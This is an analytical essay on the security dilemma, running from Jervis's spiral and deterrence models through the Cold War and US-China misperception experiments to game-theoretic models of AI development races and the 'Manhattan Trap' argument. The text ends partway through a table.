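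The second variable matters because a state with plainly defensive weapons can protect itself without frightening others. Britain's navy was not plainly defensive. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about the danger to Britain, but a navy strong enough to protect British trade could also seize German ships and colonies.

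Jervis combines the two variables into four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma is milder. A state's weapons add more to its own safety than they take from others'. |
| **Offence and defence look different** | Peaceful states can choose weapons that threaten nobody, and an aggressor's weapons give warning, but aggression may succeed. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

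He thinks most of history comes closest to the top right, but that nuclear missiles on submarines could bring the superpowers to the bottom right. The missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were of little use for finding the other side's submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. But he concedes that this no longer holds if leaders think the number of missiles matters politically, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war.

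Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, mostly because its leaders misjudged the technology. Prussia's quick victories in the previous century had persuaded them that attack would win, so they planned to strike early and expected a short war. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If the generals had known this, Jervis argues, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and Europe could have been in the safest of the four situations. War might still have broken out, but the leaders would have had more time to negotiate in the summer of 1914.

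### When the rival really is an aggressor

Everything so far assumes that the rival mainly wants to be safe. Jervis called this view the spiral model and contrasted it with a deterrence model, in which conflict comes from an aggressor who doubts that others will resist. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, leaders in both models choose a policy because they wrongly expect it to make the other side comply. In the spiral model they threaten a frightened rival, which responds by arming, while in the deterrence model they make concessions to a greedy rival, which then asks for more.

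In the 1930s Britain treated an aggressive Germany as if it were a frightened one, with disastrous results. Confronting Germany might inflame a nationalism already fed by the peace terms of 1919, but accepting its rearmament might let it get ahead militarily. Jervis argues that the British leaned towards conciliation partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. They assumed that Hitler had limited grievances which a fairer settlement could satisfy. In 1938 Britain and France let him take part of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague in March 1939 and invaded Poland that September.

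The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes security-seeking states, which want only to be safe, from greedy states, which would expand even if they were safe. The standard example of a greedy state is Nazi Germany, which Jervis notes was willing to risk its own survival for the chance to remake the world (*Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, 2001).

Randall Schweller argued in a 1996 article, *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias*, that greedy states are the main explanation for war. If every state wanted only to be safe, and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. Theorists who start with a world of peaceful states therefore leave out what made states afraid. This is a good objection to any account in which war is purely a misunderstanding. It is weaker against Herz and Jervis, because the states in their accounts don't know what the others want. A state may arm because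 some states are greedy, and then attack one that only wanted security.

John Mearsheimer, the best-known advocate of offensive realism, argues by contrast that motives hardly matter, because no state can be sure of another's intentions and the strongest state is the safest. He concludes that even a state that wants only security should seize power when it would lose little by doing so. Booth and Wheeler call this fatalist logic, and quote Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible."

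Governments that follow this advice and assume the worst miss chances to cooperate. In the assurance game, a government that always sets *p* at zero always races, and two such governments get 2 each for ever when they could have had 4. Such a government also can't learn that its rival is friendly, because it has decided in advance that friendly behaviour proves nothing. Posen's rule makes most sense where one wrong guess would be fatal, which is true of some surprise attacks but not of most disputes.

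Some states that only want security are as dangerous as greedy ones. In 1799 the French government wanted to keep what it had won in the revolutionary wars, and believed it could do so only by attacking the coalition against it. Its defensive motives made its neighbours no safer. Jervis later called a security dilemma "deep" when both sides would settle for safety but no available arrangement could make both feel safe. A state that learns its rival is afraid therefore can't be sure that concessions will calm it.

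Leaders may also choose between the two models for reasons that have little to do with the rival. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report four studies, including an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign-policy leaders. They find that quick, intuitive thinking favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thinking favours diplomacy. This doesn't show which is right in a given case, since choosing diplomacy with Hitler would have been a mistake even after careful thought. But the studies suggest that the lack of time in a crisis will push leaders towards the deterrence model whoever the rival is.

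### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. By 1958, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after deploying their first, and 500 within another year or two. The United States seemed about to fall behind, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

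The gap was in America's favour. Satellite photographs helped to correct the estimates, and in September 1961 the agencies put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was too high, since the Soviet Union appears to have had only four in service. The United States already had more, and by 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles.

This was a plain misperception, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it. He boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages, because he hoped a reputation for strength would make up for the lack of it. American politics also contributed. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalls that Democrats accused President Eisenhower of neglecting the country's military strength, a charge Jervis came to find questionable. He wonders whether his wish to find fault with Republicans had influenced his own early views.

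Khrushchev's secret placement of missiles in Cuba in 1962 shows how hard it can be to separate fear from greed, because the answer depends on how far back one traces his reasons. Jervis's 2001 article explains that the crisis looks at first like a security dilemma, because the Americans had misjudged the Soviet missile programme and the Soviets had exaggerated the danger to Cuba and themselves. Later research suggested that Khrushchev also wanted the missiles to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks like greed. But he probably wanted to do that to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks like fear.

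### Acting without knowing which rival it is

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) defends Jervis's theory as a rational foundation for the spiral model. On this view, two states that only want security can end up competing even if both reason well, because neither can be sure what the other wants. Glaser accepts that some states are greedy, but thinks the security dilemma still matters. A government that can't tell which kind of rival it faces has to weigh the danger of provoking a frightened one against the danger of tempting a greedy one, and should look for policies that do tolerably well against both.

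Suppose, using invented numbers, that a threatening build-up does a state no harm if its rival is greedy, but 6 units of harm if the rival is merely afraid, because it sets off a needless arms race. Concessions do no harm if the rival is afraid, but 10 units if it is greedy. Strong defences that can't easily support an attack do 2 units of harm in either case. The build-up is then best only if the chance that the rival is greedy is above two thirds, and concessions are best only if it is below 20%. Between those limits the defences are best, so hawks and doves whose estimates both fall in that range can agree on the policy even if they disagree about the rival.

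This works only if such defences exist. Where attack has a large advantage, or where every useful weapon can also support an attack, the government still has to guess. Glaser also notes that a state can be both greedy and insecure, so a threat may deter it from one kind of aggression while giving it a new reason for another.

Another weakness of the labels is that governments contain people with different aims. Van Jackson, who worked in the Pentagon under President Obama, argues in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* that it can be hard to say whether a whole state is defensive or aggressive, but easy to find officials who are clearly one or the other. A rival's policy may therefore change because different people win the internal debate, and threats or concessions from abroad can affect who wins.

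In his 1976 book, Jervis advises people who are arguing about a rival to ask themselves what the rival could do that would show their view is wrong. If they can't think of anything, their view isn't based on the rival's behaviour.

### The Cold War as a test

The Cold War is probably the best case for testing these ideas, because it lasted for decades and many of the archives later opened. Jervis wrote in 2001 that if it was a security dilemma, both sides would have been preoccupied with defence, regretted the conflict and looked for ways to reduce it, held back mainly by the fear that the other would exploit them. Behaviour alone can't show whether it was one, because a state may take the same hostile action out of fear or ambition.

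He concludes that the conflict was fundamentally a clash between two social systems, and that mutual security was out of reach. Soviet leaders saw politics as a struggle between classes and did not want to preserve the world as it was, although the archives had not revealed any serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. American leaders mostly acted out of fear, but they thought safety required weakening the Soviet Union, which in practice was hard to distinguish from expansion.

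The Korean War fits both models at different moments. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 because he was convinced the United States would not resist, the mistake the deterrence model describes. Western leaders then took the invasion as proof that he would run high risks to expand, although he had thought the risk was low.

Jervis finds the security dilemma most clearly in the arms competition between the United States and the Soviet Union from the mid-1960s, once both could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Each believed the other wanted superiority for political gain, but the evidence suggests both mainly feared inferiority. In Europe, the Soviet Union kept a larger army than it needed and organized it for attack. Western leaders had to assume the worst, so the United States built more nuclear forces, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. Jervis thinks a defensive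 posture would have served Soviet interests much earlier, as Mikhail Gorbachev eventually realized. Few Soviet civilian leaders knew much about the military's plans, and Leonid Brezhnev and his immediate successors avoided challenging the generals.

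## Do Americans and Chinese misread each other's intentions?

In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian and had visited the Soviet Union, wrote that the distorted Soviet picture of the United States was "curiously similar to our view of them". He called this a mirror image and warned that it could become self-fulfilling. In the US Army War College monograph *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) sees the same pattern between the United States and China, with each describing the other's actions as expansionist. American defence officials call China the "pacing threat", and the Chinese government calls the United States the "strong enemy".

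If the American and Chinese governments each accuse the other of trying to expand, they could both be right. Showing that Americans misread China's intentions would require knowing what those intentions are, and scholars disagree about that. Abbe cites a 2025 article by David Kang and colleagues, who argue that "the vision of China that exists in Washington is dangerously wrong", but many people in Washington would say that Kang's view is the dangerously wrong one.

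Experiments can answer narrower questions, such as whether people overlook how their own country's actions look from abroad, and whether new information or imagining the other country's perspective changes their minds.

### The same blind spot in both countries

The most direct test is *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), for which Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They tested whether people assume that the other side knows their own country's actions are defensive, the error Jervis found in the 1949 Senate hearing. They found evidence of this error in both publics, and it was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

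Abbe reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be catching up. She also reviews research in which Americans tend to explain an ambiguous act by the character of the person who did it, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. If people judged foreign governments the same way, Chinese respondents should have found it easier to see fear behind American actions, but Abbe doubts that these habits of thought translate directly into an advantage for either side. Geography may matter more, since American forces patrol near China's coast and Chinese forces rarely come near America's. If so, some of the extra suspicion in China isn't bias.

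Patriotism alone doesn't seem to be the cause. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, compared surveys of elites and ordinary people in both countries in 2015. It found large gaps in how the two sides saw each other's basic traits, but people who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily look down on the other. This fits Brewer's view that pride in one's own group and hostility to others have separate causes.

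Whether patriotism goes with hawkish views depends on what people mean by patriotism. *Professor Kai Quek*, a University of Hong Kong summary of Quek's research, describes parallel surveys in which most Chinese respondents and about a third of Americans understood patriotism as nationalism. People who understood it this way also preferred more hawkish foreign policies.

### Why imagining the other side can backfire

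Herz hoped that leaders would become less suspicious if they learned to see themselves as their rivals saw them. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this idea by prompting people to take the other country's perspective. The prompt often shifted people's policy preferences towards escalation. They conclude that scholars have overstated the calming effect of empathy, and that empathy can backfire when people feel that a rival threatens their identity or goals.

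According to Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, people who took an adversary's perspective could either escalate or de-escalate in response to the same action, depending on their prior beliefs about the adversary. This makes sense because people rely on their existing beliefs about a rival to imagine its thoughts. An American who is sure that Chinese leaders want to drive the United States out of Asia will imagine them planning to do it, and may become more alarmed.

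Even accurate empathy can make restraint look less attractive, because in Kydd's theory a trustworthy rival may still race out of fear. An American who looks at her country's policy from Beijing's point of view may conclude that China is more peaceful than she had thought, but too frightened to hold back. She would then favour racing despite thinking better of China. Her new understanding would be more useful if she had a way to reassure China.

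Other studies are more encouraging. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, asked Americans about cooperating with China or India on climate change or on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Taking the other country's perspective increased support for cooperation, but only among people with weak ties to a political party. It made no difference whether the partner was China or India. Perspective-taking doesn't seem to have backfired for anyone here, perhaps because questions about a joint project give people less reason to imagine a hostile plan than questions about a military rivalry do.

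*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, reanalyses data from experiments in both countries and reports that perspective-taking made people less keen to escalate. It has not been peer-reviewed, so it is weak evidence against the published result, but it suggests the direction of the effect isn't settled. Nationalism predicted hawkish views much more consistently.

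### Trying to understand is not the same as understanding

People who advise others to put themselves in the other side's shoes assume that those who try will mostly succeed. Researchers can rarely check this with governments, because governments keep their real fears secret. Landau-Wells checked it with 839 Americans, using climate change and illegal immigration, two issues that frighten some of them but not others.

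Half the participants considered one of the issues and rated how much each of nine possible harms, such as physical injury or financial loss, concerned them. The other half guessed how people worried about that issue would answer. Worried people's answers varied widely, so Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that such people might plausibly give. As a baseline, she compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers.

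The guessers did better than chance overall, but only because of those who also thought the issue was dangerous. The others did no better than chance, and in many cases worse. Their wrong guesses were still closer to the truth than random ones, so they had tried, but with a mistaken idea of what worried people were like. Sharing the belief that the issue was dangerous made the odds of an accurate guess two to three times as high, and shared party or ideology didn't fully explain this. Asking people to think about the worried group's emotions first didn't significantly help.

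This makes empathy a less promising solution to the security dilemma, because the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. An American who sees missile defence as harmless has to guess why others fear it, just as someone who isn't worried about climate change has to guess why others are.

This is only one study, with American participants and no adversary. Its task was also easier than a real one in one important way, because the worried people disagreed so much that many different guesses counted as right. Far fewer guesses would be right for an analyst trying to work out why one Chinese leader feels threatened. The analyst may know a lot about that leader, but the leader has reasons to mislead the analyst.

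Abbe instead recommends perspective *seeking*, meaning looking for evidence about what the rival thinks and using it to test one's assumptions. Jervis similarly advises asking what would prove one's view wrong. Both countries are poorly placed to gather such evidence. Abbe notes that few Americans speak a Chinese language, few Chinese speak English, and people have travelled less between the two countries since the pandemic began in 2020.

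### Four reminders that did little

If imagination is unreliable, information might work better. Mark Bell and Quek tested this in *How Intractable Is the Security Dilemma?* (2025), with parallel surveys in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider one of four things that theorists expect to make the dilemma milder:

- Weapons for defence can look different from weapons for attack.
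- The two economies depend on each other, so a conflict would be expensive for both.
- Both countries have nuclear weapons, so neither could expect to conquer the other.
- The other side may be arming out of the same fear.

According to the University of Hong Kong, none of these reminders appeared to reduce people's sense of threat easily. Bell and Quek take this as support for the pessimistic view that the security dilemma is relatively hard to resolve, at least between the United States and China.

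I don't think that result refutes Jervis, because his claim is about cases where defensive weapons really can be told apart from offensive ones, and a sentence in a survey doesn't make that possible.

 
The result counts more heavily against the hope that governments could calm their publics just by explaining the theory to them.

Trade may also be less reassuring than theorists expect. In an experiment during the US-China trade war, Quek and Eddy Yeung found that when both countries gained from trade, people wanted their own country to gain more. Tajfel's schoolboys had the same preference. But the people in Quek and Yeung's experiment did not want an advantage that came from the other country's losses, so they seem to have wanted to be ahead more than to do harm.

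One small experiment did find that information about trade changed how people behaved. In it, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews in which experts described US-China economic interdependence more positively or more negatively. They then played a game in which they could strike first at a Chinese or a Japanese player. The positive interviews reduced first strikes against Chinese players but not Japanese ones. The negative interviews made people angrier about China's rise, which led to more strikes against Chinese players. People struck mainly because they feared being attacked, rather than for gain.

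An interview may be more persuasive than a line in a survey, but the experiment had only 127 participants. Even if the researchers had split them into just two equal groups, the margin of error on a difference in strike rates could have been about 17 percentage points either way. The experiment also can't show whether the effect would last beyond the session or persist after an interview with an expert who disagreed. Bell and Quek's result deserves more weight because they studied both countries twice.

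### Feeling strong and feeling threatened

Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that a country feels more threatened when it believes it is ahead, because a sense of power makes people rely more on gut feelings and prior beliefs, which tend to exaggerate threats. On this view, weaker parties have to pay closer attention to others because others can hurt them. Jervis had noticed something similar when he wrote that "increased power brings with it new fears."

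In July 2021, Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was about to build a nuclear bomb and had a 10% chance of eventually using it against them. Some led a country much stronger than the neighbour, with a 90% chance of destroying the nuclear programme in an attack. The rest led a country of similar strength, with a 10% chance of destroying it. Those leading the stronger country rated the neighbour about 0.25 points more threatening on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was larger among people who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

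An experiment with 1,434 American adults in May 2024 added a much weaker country, whose attack had only a 5% chance of success. Leaders of the much stronger country were more inclined than leaders of the weaker one to think their neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also keener to attack, by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale.

The second effect is much bigger, but it is weak evidence that power distorts judgement, because even a calm leader would be more willing to attack when the attack is more likely to work. If the neighbour has a 10% chance of using its bomb, an attack that works 90% of the time reduces that risk by 9 percentage points, while one that works 5% of the time reduces it by half a point.

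The same problem affects Pomeroy's evidence that intuition explains the results. He measured intuitive thinking partly by whether people agreed that risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. But someone with a 90% chance of success has good reason to agree. His separate experiment on a future crisis over Taiwan is more convincing on this point. Americans who had to answer under time pressure were more likely to see China as a serious threat and to think it had aggressive intentions.

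Pomeroy also looked for the pattern among people closer to power. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who felt that Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. Each additional point on his index of felt power was associated with roughly double the odds of calling the United States a threat, and this association held after he adjusted for membership in the ruling party. But neither belief need have caused the other, because Russians who trust official accounts could have learned from them both that Russia was strong again and that the West was hostile.

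For the Cold War, he analysed 300 volumes of American foreign-policy documents, containing more than 142 million words. A computer model placed words close together if similar words usually appeared within six words of them. Words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats were closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness. At a meeting in March 1970, for example, President Nixon said, "The United States is the first nation in the world in strength," and his officials listed the ways Soviet missiles might endanger it.

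The documents are valuable because officials wrote them for one another, not the public. But the list of strength words included variants of "capable", which military analysts routinely use in threat assessments. Some of the closeness may therefore reflect professional vocabulary rather than what officials felt.

Earlier experiments also had conflicting results. Pomeroy cites one in which people with a stronger military perceived less threat, and another in which the military balance did not affect support for aggression. His own evidence is broader, and he found no case in which a sense of power reduced perceived threat, but the direct effects in his two main experiments are small.

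If Pomeroy is right, American leaders won't feel safer by extending their lead over China. Trump said that America was leading "by a lot" and also that someone wanted to stop it, a combination that is consistent with Pomeroy's argument. Pomeroy expects the same of rising powers, so China's leaders could feel more threatened as their country catches up. A lead may still be useful, because people in a stronger country can be safer even if they feel less safe, and Pomeroy measured only the feeling.

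### From the public to the people who decide

Most of these participants will never negotiate with a foreign government, and the results might not apply to leaders, who have more experience and better information. Kertzer examined this objection in 2022 by comparing 162 pairs of experimental results, each showing how political elites and ordinary people responded to the same treatment. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their political attitudes come from who joins the elite rather than from what its members have learned about foreign policy.

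That makes survey experiments more useful than they first appear, but a foreign minister, unlike a survey respondent, can ask for intelligence, wait a week or telephone the other side. Better information doesn't guarantee a better reading, however. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was, even though their compatriots had no reason to hide their views and pollsters had been asking about them for years.

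Leaders also decide in groups, which may not correct their members' mistakes. In a large experiment reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues asked people, either alone or in small groups, to judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. The groups started with significantly higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived.

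As a hypothetical example, suppose an individual thinks a rival is 60% likely to stand firm and lowers this to 40% after a conciliatory gesture. A group starts at 70% and falls only to 62% after the same gesture, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 22. Resolve differs from hostility, since a frightened country can be very determined to defend itself, and a group that overestimates a rival's resolve may back away from a confrontation as easily as prepare for one. The slow updating is more worrying, because a committee will have trouble noticing that a rival really has changed course.

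In three earlier group experiments, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish policies. One of these is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because their opponent made it. Neither giving the group a leader nor making its membership more diverse did much to reduce these biases.

Real advisers do influence leaders' decisions, but they don't always make leaders more cautious. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views.

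Public opinion can also limit what leaders can do. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people about a leader who made concessions in a territorial crisis. Approval rose above the baseline for making concessions when the leader cited China's peaceful identity, the harm conflict would do to its development or mediation by the United Nations. It fell below the baseline when he backed down in response to American military threats, especially among nationalists. An American threat meant to make Chinese leaders concede could therefore make conceding harder, even if they read American intentions correctly.

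## How does hostility between competitors make an AI race more dangerous?

A government or company that fears its rival may rush to get ahead. If the technology is dangerous, rushing can mean skipping tests or using a system before anyone understands it, which could cause an accident that harms everyone. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races. These show how hostility, a narrow lead or better information would change the competitors' choices if the models' assumptions held. They can't be used to work out how likely a disaster is, because the researchers choose the numbers that go into them.

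### The enmity model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus *s*, builds its AI first, so taking precautions slows a team down. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

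Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere and ending humanity, so even his enmity towards Nazi Germany was below 1 on this scale. A government can have high enmity without hatred if it expects a victorious rival to dominate it.

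Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader takes full precautions, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. With an enmity of 0.5, the follower gets 0.5 if it lets the leader win and almost 0.8 if it overtakes, so it overtakes. The leader then cuts its precautions a little to get back in front, the follower cuts again, and so on.

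The cuts stop when overtaking no longer pays. To beat a leader with safety *s*, the follower must reduce its own safety to just below *s* minus the lead, and that is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower leaves the leader alone only if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − lead,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead/*e*. The safest level the leader can afford is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

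| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Follower's payoff if the leader wins | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Halving the enmity between competitors makes the leader as safe as doubling its lead would. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions.

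Armstrong and colleagues assign all teams the same level of enmity, but the condition above depends only on the follower's. So even a leader that means no harm has to cut its precautions if the follower fears it. If the follower's enmity rises from 0.25 to 1 because it wrongly comes to believe that the leader plans to crush it, the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 80%, even though the leader's intentions haven't changed.

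Enmity also makes it harder for competitors to agree not to race. At an enmity of 0.5, the race leaves the leader with 0.4 and the follower with 0.2. If the follower promised to stay behind, the leader could take full precautions, and they would get 1 and 0.5 instead. Both would gain, but the follower could get almost 0.8 by breaking its promise, so the agreement would need a penalty for doing so. At an enmity of 1, the follower wouldn't want the agreement, because the leader's safe victory is worth nothing to it.

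### More competitors and more information

To see how the number of teams matters, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at 0. If the range is wide, teams differ a lot in skill and cutting corners gains them relatively little. If it is narrow, a weak team can win by being reckless. For capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

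| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the best team is then more likely to have a close rival. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and the range of capability is wide. If capability ranges from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

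Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would put them in front. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. This is harder to believe now that companies publish test scores for each new model.

In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a number called decisiveness to describe how reliably a better score brings victory. A team that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves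 a team's chance of winning.

They also find that learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions to get ahead if they discover they are close. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if decisiveness, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. A policy of revealing more about AI progress could therefore help or harm, depending on how much AI research depends on luck.

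Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States then put far more money into building it. The change fits the model, but the United States' entry into the war would also explain it, and more simply.

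Their other cases have a similar weakness, because they judged how far apart the competitors were in hindsight. They count the space race as a close contest, in which the launch of Sputnik made the United States hurry, and the missile race as one in which Americans wrongly believed they were far behind. But in October 1957 an American official might well have thought the Soviet lead in space was large.

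### The laggard that gambles

In the models so far, each competitor chooses its precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that can wait and learn. Each starts with limited knowledge of a new technology and has some chance of learning more in every round. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without this risk.

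In the enmity model, a smaller lead always means more risk, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it can mean less. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with what it already knows, the laggard waits, and the risk goes up if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning, it gambles on a technology it barely understands. It would be more careful if it caught up, because it could then build something equally powerful with less risk.

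The two models differ because catching up in the enmity model doesn't teach a team anything about safety. In AI, whether it does probably depends on how the team that is behind catches up. A state that spends years on its own research may learn what can go wrong, but one that steals a finished system could gain the capability without much of that knowledge.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20%, neither state uses it; they hold off while one is ahead and use the weaker version if they draw level. If the most powerful version has a risk below about 17%, both use it at once. Safety research that reduced that risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead the states to switch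 to a version more than three times as dangerous as the weaker one.

This argument is about partial improvements and isn't a reason to avoid safety research in general. If the advance had reduced the risk to 2%, the world would have been better off. Rivals with high enmity may also be willing to use the most powerful version even without a safety improvement, in which case every improvement helps. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in this model, so Stafford and colleagues are more confident about building trust than about helping the laggard or the leader.

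*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In the experiment, 338 people played a game in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. That chance could reach at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

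In the two tests the researchers had registered in advance, players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, with nearly double the odds in the fullest analyses.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, players were less likely to take risks if they were ahead, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, being ahead was estimated to increase risk-taking. Because everyone was in a race, the experiment can't show whether racing makes people less careful than they would be on their own. It does suggest that people match an opponent's recklessness,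 so a government that mistook a cautious rival for a reckless one might take more risks itself.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a common case for racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) undermines itself. Many people who want their country to race accept that racing is dangerous but think losing would be worse. They assume that ASI would be militarily decisive and that governments know this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they make a race too dangerous to be worth starting.

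They say ASI would be decisive only if military power jumped suddenly and the winner could neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up or intervene. But a sudden jump would also leave little time to work out how to control the system.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a government might avoid an attack by a rival that wants to stop its project:

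- The rival might not understand what ASI could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and there would be no need to beat it.
- The government might hide the project, which would be hard with something that needs enormous data centres.
- The rival might expect to win the race itself. But then the race is close, and nobody has a comfortable lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem, because the lead disappears if the rival can steal the research, and the rival has more reason to attack if it can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

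This is a strong reply to anyone confident in both premises. It is weaker against someone who is unsure whether ASI would be decisive, because that person could want a lead as insurance while expecting rivals to be too unsure of the danger to risk a war over it. The argument also assumes that governments can tell a race to ASI from ordinary competition in AI. Katzke and Futerman think the size of its data centres would make an ASI project stand out, but they concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. It is also unclear when a company that keeps improving a commercial product has started an ASI project.

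### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. But they chose the numbers to illustrate the game, so the low threshold isn't evidence about real governments.

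Suppose that, on the enmity model's scale, a government values its own successful ASI at 1 and a disaster at 0, and that its enmity is 1, so a rival's success is also worth 0. A country that builds ASI without competition has a 10% risk of disaster. If two countries race, the risk is 40% and each is equally likely to win. For the government, racing alone is then worth 0.9, racing against the rival is worth 0.3, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. The answer also depends on how much the government values a world in which nobody builds ASI.

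| Value of nobody building ASI | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races | Game |
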